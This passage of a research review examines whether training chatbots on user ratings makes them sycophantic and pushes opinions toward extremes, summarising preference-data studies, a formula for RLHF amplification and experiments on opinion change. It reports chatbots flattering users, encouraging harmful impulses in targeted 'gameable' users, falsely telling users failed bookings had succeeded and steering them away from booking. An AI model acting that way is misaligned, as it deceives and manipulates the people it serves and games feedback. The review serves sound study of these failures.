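Slingshot AI trains its chatbot Ash partly on whether users return, arguing that people have to come back to benefit. Zhu and colleagues found that training on predicted returns alone achieved little, because one answer barely affects whether someone returns days later. They instead combined 26 predictions about users' behaviour, including whether they would show insight, express appreciation or complain. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points.

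They also simulated a chatbot that chose whichever answer was most likely to make the user agree with it. This produced 95% of the combined score's gain in predicted returns, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Zhu and colleagues call this sycophancy and didn't release it. They measured users' agreement with the chatbot, whereas sycophancy is the chatbot agreeing with users, but a chatbot can easily get someone's agreement by repeating what they already think.

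Much less is known about some companion apps. Nie and colleagues call the methods behind Character.AI and Replika opaque. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI made such a test part of its release process.

Users can also influence what a company offers by complaining. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people objected to GPT-5's colder tone that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, despite more protests from users. Fortune (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model each day.

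## Do people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them?

The people who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o may have missed its agreement, its warmth or its familiar manner. A thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose Joan tells a chatbot that tolls have reduced traffic in other cities, which is true, that a proposed toll won't cost anyone anything, which is false, and that it would be fair, which is debatable. If she likes an answer that agrees with all three claims, she may be rewarding accuracy on the first, flattery on the second and a shared opinion on the third. Only the flattery and the shared opinion matter to the question of whether chatbots push people toward extreme opinions.

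Ratings also differ from enjoyment, trust and the wish to use a chatbot again. Someone could enjoy a flattering answer but rate it as useless, or trust a blunt answer but not want to use the chatbot again. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed agreeable chatbots more than disagreeable ones, but this is only indirect evidence about which answers they would rate highly.

### Choosing between two answers

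In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers, the kind of data companies use to train reward models. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website vote for the better of two answers, usually from different models. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers split each choice into pairs of answers.

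The researchers used a language model to grade the answers. It first gave each claim in the user's message a label such as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. If an answer failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, the model marked the agreement as inappropriate. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items.

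The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Both equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer | Gap in points | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
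| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets, which keeps the gaps small. But a reward model can't learn anything about agreement from two answers that agree with the user equally, so the last column is a better guide to what it would learn. A 59% preference corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.36 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

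Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and say that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. The gaps for particular kinds of claim support this only in part:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
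| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, the gap is largest for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to these claims. Joan's view that the toll is fair is closest to the third row, where all three gaps are positive.

The researchers also compared how often the chosen and rejected answers agreed inappropriately. The rates differed by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because, in at least 80% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, people chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are not much below the 59% for agreement in general.

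When only one of two Chatbot Arena answers challenged the user without good reason, people chose the other 74% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of unjustified criticism.

These results don't isolate the effect of agreement, because the answers also differed in length, tone and quality. The grading is noisy too. Two other language models produced similar overall gaps, but any two of the three graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time when judging which answer, if either, was more agreeable. Random grading errors shrink the gaps, so the real preference may be somewhat stronger.

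It isn't clear why Community Alignment is so different. Language doesn't explain the difference, because the gap among its English examples was only 0.7 points. Its conversations contain more about users and less about facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. If so, Joan's thumbs-up is closer to a Chatbot Arena vote. They also found that grading rules for automated judges and profiles of the user can increase agreement, so human ratings may not be the main source of that agreement.

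### Users who signal that they don't want objections

The grader also judged how open each user seemed to disagreement. Users with low openness sounded defensive, signalled that they wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, while those with high openness invited criticism. Comparing the two groups is the closest these data come to testing for confirmation bias in ratings. If a user says something true, an answer that agrees is accurate whether or not the user is open to criticism, so someone who cared only about accuracy would rate it equally highly in both cases.

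In every dataset, when users made valid claims, those with low openness preferred the more agreeable answer by a wider margin than more open users did. The margins were 21.8 points versus 13.4 in Chatbot Arena, 19.3 versus 13.9 in HH-RLHF, and 8.6 versus 3.2 in Community Alignment. A preference for accuracy doesn't easily explain the extra 5 to 8 points. Chatbot Arena users who made an invalid claim but invited criticism preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

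Other comparisons are less consistent across datasets. For contested claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 18.8 points at low openness and 6.0 at medium openness, and HH-RLHF showed a similar difference. In Community Alignment, the gap was smaller at low openness (6.2 points) than at medium (11.6). When wrong agreement could do more harm, the preference for agreeable answers grew in Chatbot Arena but shrank in HH-RLHF.

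Openness is also a language model's judgment of the message, so it may reflect the topic or the user's mood. A better test would first ask people their opinion of the toll, then have supporters and opponents rate the same two answers, one for the toll and one against it.

### Ratings of advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where users have an interest in hearing that they were right. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since people affirmed 39% of the actions in one set of advice questions and none in a set of 2,000 Reddit posts. The researchers had chosen only posts where the Reddit community judged the poster to be in the wrong.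 The models sided with those posters 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the endorsing reply raised or lowered the average, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

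| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
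| Willingness to repair the conflict | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |

If Reddit's verdicts were right, accuracy can't explain the higher ratings in the first two experiments, because the endorsing replies were wrong. Warmth doesn't explain them either, since a warmer, more human style had no significant effect on quality ratings.

The preference was moderate. Judging by the confidence interval, quality ratings in the live chat differed by about a third of a standard deviation. This means a random person from the endorsing group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time, much as in Chatbot Arena.

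The replies affected people's judgement of themselves more than their ratings of the replies. But the experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore don't show how much the endorsing replies raised people's conviction and how much the critical ones lowered it. The difference in ratings is also hard to interpret, since people may dislike criticism more than they like praise.

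Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. The chatbots were unlabelled and had identical instructions on tone and formatting. When asked to pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot. The published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%.

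Participants who preferred the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for information. So people may want to continue a conversation without thinking that the advice is better, and the company can't tell from a thumbs-up which of the two they mean.

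There is less evidence about ratings from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports higher approval ratings for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the chatbot might distort beliefs. But this group of conversations also includes ones where users hand their decisions over to the chatbot, so the result is consistent with people preferring answers that agree with them but doesn't really test it.

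### Whether people notice sycophancy and mark it down

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether a chatbot that always agrees gets the best ratings, as one might expect if people reward agreement. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were given mildly and strongly sycophantic instructions, and the baseline had no instructions. On one test with two possible answers, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. In another test, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers. The objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

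Two hundred people in the United States then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective version lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the baseline on any of these ratings.

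Participants rated the most accurate version lower, but extra sycophancy neither raised nor lowered their ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The results suggest that ratings level off once a chatbot is about as agreeable as an ordinary one, although tone may also have played a part. The objective version was told to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of style.

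They also didn't ask participants whether the chatbot was flattering them. The policy questions had no correct answer, so participants had little chance to notice the kind of mistakes the strongly sycophantic version made in the factual test. People might well penalise a chatbot that abandons a correct answer about their tax return.

The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Opinions moved away from neutral in 28.3% of discussions with the baseline and 26.4% with the strongly sycophantic version, but only 19.0% with the objective one. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. In a second study, 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

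Other researchers have looked more directly at whether people notice flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news article about the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reports that participants rated the endorsing and critical chatbots as equally objective. The article's interpretation is that they couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. But Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in the same article that users know chatbots flatter them but miss the effect it has on them. Both could be true if people recognise flattery in general but not in a reply about their own conflict. The endorsing replies rarely told users outright that they were right and often used neutral, academic language.

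People easily notice sycophancy when researchers ask them to look for it. In one experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated sycophantic chatbots 2.17 standard deviations higher than other chatbots on uncritical agreement, a very large difference. But people who notice sycophancy don't always dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed posts by ChatGPT users and found that some complained that praise for every idea made the feedback meaningless, while others valued the validation as support.

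People seem to favour agreement only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels of validation, from critical to gushing. Participants found the replies more sycophantic as the level rose, but trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell. Training that followed such reactions closely would favour a fairly agreeable chatbot over one that praises everything.

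### Agreement or something more extreme

People probably do give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, but the preference is moderate. When two answers differ in how far they agree with the user, people pick the one that agrees more about six times in ten in the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF datasets, and hardly more than half the time in Community Alignment. The preference seems stronger among people who want validation, and when people choose which chatbot to keep talking to about a personal matter. Thumbs-up ratings could favour agreement more or less than these figures suggest, because users decide when to give them. If people who want validation give them more often, the ratings will overstate how much other users prefer agreement.

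None of these experiments tested whether people prefer answers more extreme than their own view. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale, an answer arguing for Joan's own position of +0.3 and one arguing for +0.7 could both count as explicit validation. Yu and Rau's highest level adds more praise but not necessarily a more extreme position, and trust had already started to fall by that level. Naveed and Fain instructed their strongly sycophantic version to reinforce whatever the user believed, but they didn't measure whether its arguments were more extreme than the user's own.

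The evidence therefore supports at most a preference for mirroring, which in Rossi and colleagues' model holds an opinion in place without making it more extreme. To test for overshoot, researchers could ask people for their opinion of the toll, then have them rate equally long, polite and accurate answers arguing for positions from +0.1 to +1. Joan's ratings would rise all the way to +1 if people rate answers the way readers click in Rossi and colleagues' model, but would peak at +0.3 if people prefer the closest match, as Lanzetti and colleagues assume.

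## Does training on ratings make a chatbot more agreeable?

Premise 2 is that training on people's moderate preference for agreement makes a chatbot agree more. Whether it does depends on what else the ratings reward and how the chatbot already behaves. Researchers also disagree about how much of current chatbots' agreeableness comes from this kind of training.

### The condition for an increase

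Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when agreement increases. They start from the formula introduced earlier for balancing an answer's reward, r, against the penalty for distance from the starting model. It is simpler to write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ (a weaker penalty) means stronger optimisation:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λr)

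Suppose Joan writes that the toll won't cost anyone anything, which is false. The starting model agrees with her in a share p of its answers and corrects her in the rest. Let A be the average of e^(λr) over its agreeing answers, and C the average over its correcting answers. After training, the share that agrees is

pA / (pA + (1-p)C)

and the change from p is

p(1-p)(A-C) / (pA + (1-p)C)

Everything in the second formula except A-C is positive, so agreement rises exactly when A is larger than C. This happens when agreement is associated with a higher exponentially weighted reward among the starting model's answers.

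If every agreeing answer scores 1.0 and every correction scores 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5λ), which is 1.65 when λ = 1 and 7.39 when λ = 4.

| Agreement before training | After training, λ = 1 | After training, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 13% |
| 40% | 52% | 83% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

Training most affects a model that is roughly as likely to agree with Joan as to correct her. A model that almost always corrects her still does so 87% of the time after strong training, although its rate of agreement has risen more than sixfold. A model that already agrees 90% of the time can't agree much more often.

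In the example, all agreeing answers earn the same reward. In practice rewards vary, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the result. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and one in ten is so well explained that it earns 3. Corrections earn only 0.3 on average, so weak training increases agreement from 40% to 45% at λ = 0.5. But agreement falls to 38% at λ = 1 and 11% at λ = 2, because strong training makes the well-explained corrections much more likely. Strong training can also increase agreement if a few flattering answers earn unusually high rewards.

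Best-of-N selection, where a company generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score, can also make a chatbot more agreeable. This happens if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking. As N grows, the choice depends more on the very top of that ranking.

### From people's choices to rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer. Suppose people choose it 59% of the time in every pair, roughly the preference found in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. A model that agrees 40% of the time before training would then agree 49% of the time with a reward weight of λ = 1 and 74% with λ = 4. If the preference were 52%, as in Community Alignment, the model would agree only 42% of the time with λ = 1 and 48% with λ = 4.

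So a moderate preference can have a large effect if the optimisation is strong, and a weak preference may hardly matter. These figures assume that the answers don't differ in any other way that affects the reward. It is also hard to know what value of λ would describe a commercial chatbot, which usually learns from several rewards at once.

Shapira and colleagues point out that balancing a dataset between supporters and opponents doesn't solve the problem, because both sides reward agreement.

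Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the answer, though they didn't test this. Raters who share Joan's mistake about costs will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. Joan herself believes it, while independent raters would often know better. This matters a great deal for chatbots because a thumbs-up always comes from the person who asked.

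The experiments used quiz questions with known answers. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to stick to the facts. Three public reward models, all trained on human choices, then scored the answers. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

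That also means corrections scored higher on most prompts. Quiz questions may be a favourable case, though, because they have accurate answers that the reward model can recognise. Joan's belief that the toll is fair has no such answer that could outscore agreement. The instructions may also have affected tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging or assertive answers.

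An ordinary model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and only the answer with the highest score was kept. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers agreed more often where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less often where it had scored correction higher. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, but the experiment also showed that a gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's.

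With all prompts combined, a model trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback was more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training. This supports premise 2 more directly, but it is a single comparison, and the reward models had favoured correction on most prompts. The minority of prompts where they favoured agreement may have had larger effects, or the training may have differed from the theory in other ways.

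### Taking the bonus for agreement away

A company could subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/λ) × ln(A/C), or zero if C is at least as large as A

In the first example, this is 0.5 at every λ. It lowers the reward for agreeing from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as for correcting, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 40%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in that share, this one changes the trained model least, so it should preserve most of what the company wanted from the training.

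The penalty doesn't repair a starting model that already agrees too much. It also requires an agreement detector and a way to know when the user is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, for instance in which facts an answer leaves out, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

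The formula as written wouldn't apply to most political opinions. Joan's support for a toll isn't a false belief, so it wouldn't trigger the penalty. A company could extend the penalty to opinions, but it would then have to decide how often its chatbot should agree with them.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in training a chatbot on user approval alone. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on reactions from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

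In one of the four settings, users asked political questions that revealed a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook. One user, for example, worried that schools were neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic in favour of screens. The chatbot already agreed with users often before training, and it agreed more strongly afterwards, including with the most extreme views.

The best-known result comes from a different setting, in which users described harmful impulses such as gambling, theft or drinking. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would reward encouragement, while the rest preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving responsible advice to nearly everyone else.

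The chatbot could tell gameable users from the others because notes about each user described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent. An arbitrary cue also worked. In a version where half the users were gameable, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster.

A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings can still treat users differently. The condition A > C applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the chatbot knows about the user. If agreement earns higher ratings from people who sound defensive but not from people who invite criticism, a single model can learn to agree with the first group and argue with the second.

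Williams and colleagues expected ordinary safeguards to work better than they did. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests, which could make a company think it had solved the problem. Those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

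They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but not reliably. In a setting where a booking tool kept failing, the chatbot had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk them out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the political and therapy settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

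The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. A larger doubt is whether the simulated users rate answers as real people do. A language model told to play an alt-right user may reward agreement far more consistently than real alt-right users do, and the researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences into the simulation. The experiment shows what training on such ratings does, but not how many people give them, or whether the few who rate answers give enough of them to have this effect. The political users also sent only one message each, so their opinions had no chance to change.

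Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human raters that wrong answers were right. The raters were outside judges rather than users.

### How much agreement comes earlier

If training on preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should be much less sycophantic just before that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. All three learned to predict text (pre-training) and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

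The researchers tested each version in three ways. They measured whether the model abandoned a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user objected, whether it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and whether it flattered people who asked for advice or avoided criticising them.

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about +0.3 points, so there is no sign of a general increase. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

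The political part of the opinion test is closest to Joan's case. The user describes their background and politics, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The table gives the share of clear answers that side with the user, where 50% would be neutral.

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 69.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
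| OLMo 3 | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Tülu 3 | 66.6% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 93.1% |

Even the models trained only to predict text sided with the user about two thirds of the time. One plausible reason is that people who introduce themselves as conservatives usually go on to express conservative opinions, so a model that continues their text will often do the same. The agreement would then come from prediction rather than flattery, though a user who asks for the chatbot's opinion gets the same answer either way.

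On these political questions, preference training increased agreement in two of the three models, by 5.1 points in OLMo 3 and 3.9 in Tülu 3. SmolLM3's agreement was already at 92%, so it had little room to rise. The formula from Shapira and colleagues predicts small changes when agreement is already that high, even if the reward favours agreement.

The largest late increase came in OLMo 3's last training stage, when agreement rose from 75% to 93%. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses rewards that a program can check instead of preference pairs. They don't explain why agreement rose so much.

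They also examined the training data. In each model they found a pattern of internal activity that differed between answers agreeing and disagreeing with the user, and they measured how strongly each training example activated it. Supervised examples and preferred answers activated it to a similar degree overall, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. This supports the idea that most of the exposure came early. However, the highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were school maths problems about people such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson. These problems don't flatter the user, so the pattern may partly reflect a friendly tone or named people.

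In all three models, the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones. By this measure, the preference data leaned toward sycophancy, even though the training often did not raise the test scores.

### Whose preferences these were

The title of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests that users' preferences are mostly not to blame. That conclusion requires preference data from users, but the data for these models apparently came from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues describe preference training in general as using pairs labelled by humans, but the names of the datasets suggest that AI did the labelling. One of OLMo 3's datasets is called "llm_judged". The name of one of SmolLM3's includes a large and a small version of the model Qwen3, which suggests that the developers treated the large version's answers as better. Tülu 3's data includes a version of UltraFeedback, a collection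 that AI originally rated.

If so, the study tests preference training with mostly artificial preferences. An AI judge has no opinion about Joan's toll to defend, and the larger of two models may win because it is more accurate. The result is good evidence against blaming the training method as such, but weak evidence about live ratings, where the person who holds the opinion also rates the answer.

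Yang and colleagues also briefly examined human votes. They scored about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies on the same internal measure, and Reddit users preferred the higher-scoring reply in 52% to 53% of pairs. This is a slight lean toward sycophancy, but the voters were mostly bystanders, who have less reason than the original poster to want agreement.

User ratings could also have influenced these models indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that commercial models wrote a sizable part of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, and those models had been through preference training. If ratings had made a commercial chatbot more agreeable, an open model trained to imitate its answers would become more agreeable too, even without preference training of its own. Anyone comparing the open model's training stages would then attribute the change to supervised fine-tuning. The researchers couldn't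 test this because the commercial models' training data is secret.

### Agreement without human raters

Companies could avoid users' biases by having an AI judge rate the answers, but the judge's instructions can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading rules for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but for social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

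For each value, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with a judge that emphasised the value and once with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers, compared with 36.93% for those trained to favour the opposite. A model trained with neutral rules did so in 37.89%.

The effect is small but consistent, since the gap was positive for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The gap also grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500, and was still growing when training ended.

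The average is weak evidence about typical grading rules, because the researchers deliberately picked values that made a judge favour sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. A company that replaces user ratings with an AI judge therefore needs to check the judge for the same bias.

### What to expect from live ratings

Both findings would be expected if the effect of training depends on the starting model and on how much more the training rewards agreement than disagreement. Simulated users who strongly rewarded agreement produced a much more agreeable chatbot. In the three open models, which were already agreeable for other reasons, preference data that seems to come mostly from AI produced small increases and decreases in agreeableness.

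Live ratings probably fall between these cases. The human choices in the previous section moderately favour agreement, and ratings by the person who asked the question may favour it more. If a company gives such ratings substantial weight without offsetting the bias, its chatbot will probably become somewhat more agreeable. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is consistent with this. But judging by the open models, a company that stopped using ratings altogether would still have an agreeable chatbot.

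Ratings might also make a chatbot more agreeable by making it warmer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful when it was trained on hearts from users, and it may have become more agreeable too, even if users gave hearts for warmth and didn't care whether the chatbot agreed with them.

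Meta could easily find out by giving the three versions from that experiment the political questions that Yang and colleagues used. If agreement rose with the weight given to heart reactions, that would directly support premise 2 with evidence from real users' reactions. A version trained on thumbs-up ratings would be an even better test, since few people react with a heart to answers about policy issues such as road tolls.

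### Agreeing with Joan or going further

All these experiments measure how often or how strongly a chatbot agrees. The effect on Joan's opinion also depends on which position the answers take. The rule behind Shapira and colleagues' theorem can also be applied to positions.

Suppose that before training, 60% of the answers Joan gets are balanced, 30% argue for her own position of +0.3, and 10% argue for +0.7. Their average position is +0.16. If people give the highest ratings to answers closest to their own position, the rewards might be 0.5 for a balanced answer, 1.0 for one at +0.3 and 0.8 for one at +0.7. Training at λ = 4 raises the share at Joan's position to 70% and moves the average to about +0.29, which is close to mirroring. With much stronger training, nearly all the answers would be at +0.3.

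If people preferred the more committed answer and rated it 1.2 instead, its share would rise from 10% to 37%. The average answer would be +0.41, which is more extreme than Joan's own view. With enough more training, nearly all the answers would be at +0.7.

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained came to endorse extreme views for users who already held them. They didn't test whether it would also offer a mild supporter like Joan a view more extreme than her own.

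## Does an agreeable chatbot make opinions more extreme?

After a conversation with a chatbot that takes her side, Joan may hold a more extreme opinion of the toll, hold the same opinion more firmly, or not change at all. In experiments, chatbots instructed to agree have made some political opinions slightly more extreme. Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with people, but on average they haven't had this effect. In one large experiment, they moved people's choices toward the middle. People become more certain more easily than they become more extreme, sometimes even while their choices become milder.

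Researchers who compare an agreeable chatbot only with a critical one, as Cheng and colleagues did for personal conflicts, can't tell which of the two changed people's views. To find out, they also need a group that doesn't discuss the issue with any chatbot.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total, on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group used the chatbot without special instructions. The researchers told the chatbot to validate a second group's views on gun control and to question a third group's. The control group chatted about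 owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28. If these are points on a scale of support from 0 to 100, the agreeing chatbot would take Joan from +0.30 to about +0.35. Extremity differed by about 5 points between the two chatbots, and nearly half of that gap came from the challenging one. Without the control group, whose conversations were about pets, the researchers could not have separated the two effects.

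The chatbot without special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The effect appeared only with a chatbot told to agree, which is not what most people use.

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy affects opinions. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or challenged the participant. Agreeing chatbots left people with more extreme opinions than disagreeing ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended instead on validation.

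This finding complicates the argument that user ratings lead to extreme opinions. If Joan taps the thumbs-up because the chatbot made her feel understood, her rating rewards validation, which had no detectable effect on extremity when it came without facts. To make people more extreme, the ratings would also have to reward one-sided facts. They might, since giving Joan facts that support her side is an obvious way to validate her. But a chatbot could also learn to be warm about her opinion while telling her what is wrong with it.

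In another large experiment, whether a chatbot agreed with people made no difference to how extreme their opinions were. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans write down their position on an issue they cared about and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. All four groups ended up with about equally extreme opinions. The experiment had no group without a political chat, so opinions in all four groups could have shifted by the same amount, but it would be odd for agreement and disagreement to have the same effect.

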